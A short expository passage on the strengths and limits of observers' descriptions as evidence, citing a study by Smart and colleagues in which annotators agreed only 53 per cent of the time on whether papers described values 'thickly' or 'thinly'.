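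The evidence here is an observer's description of what people say and do in their own surroundings. Such descriptions keep much of the context that a rating leaves out, but observers have to decide what to include and what it means, and they may disagree. Smart and colleagues asked annotators whether each paper described values "thickly", in their social setting, or "thinly", as something to calculate with. The annotators gave the same answer only 53 per cent of the time.
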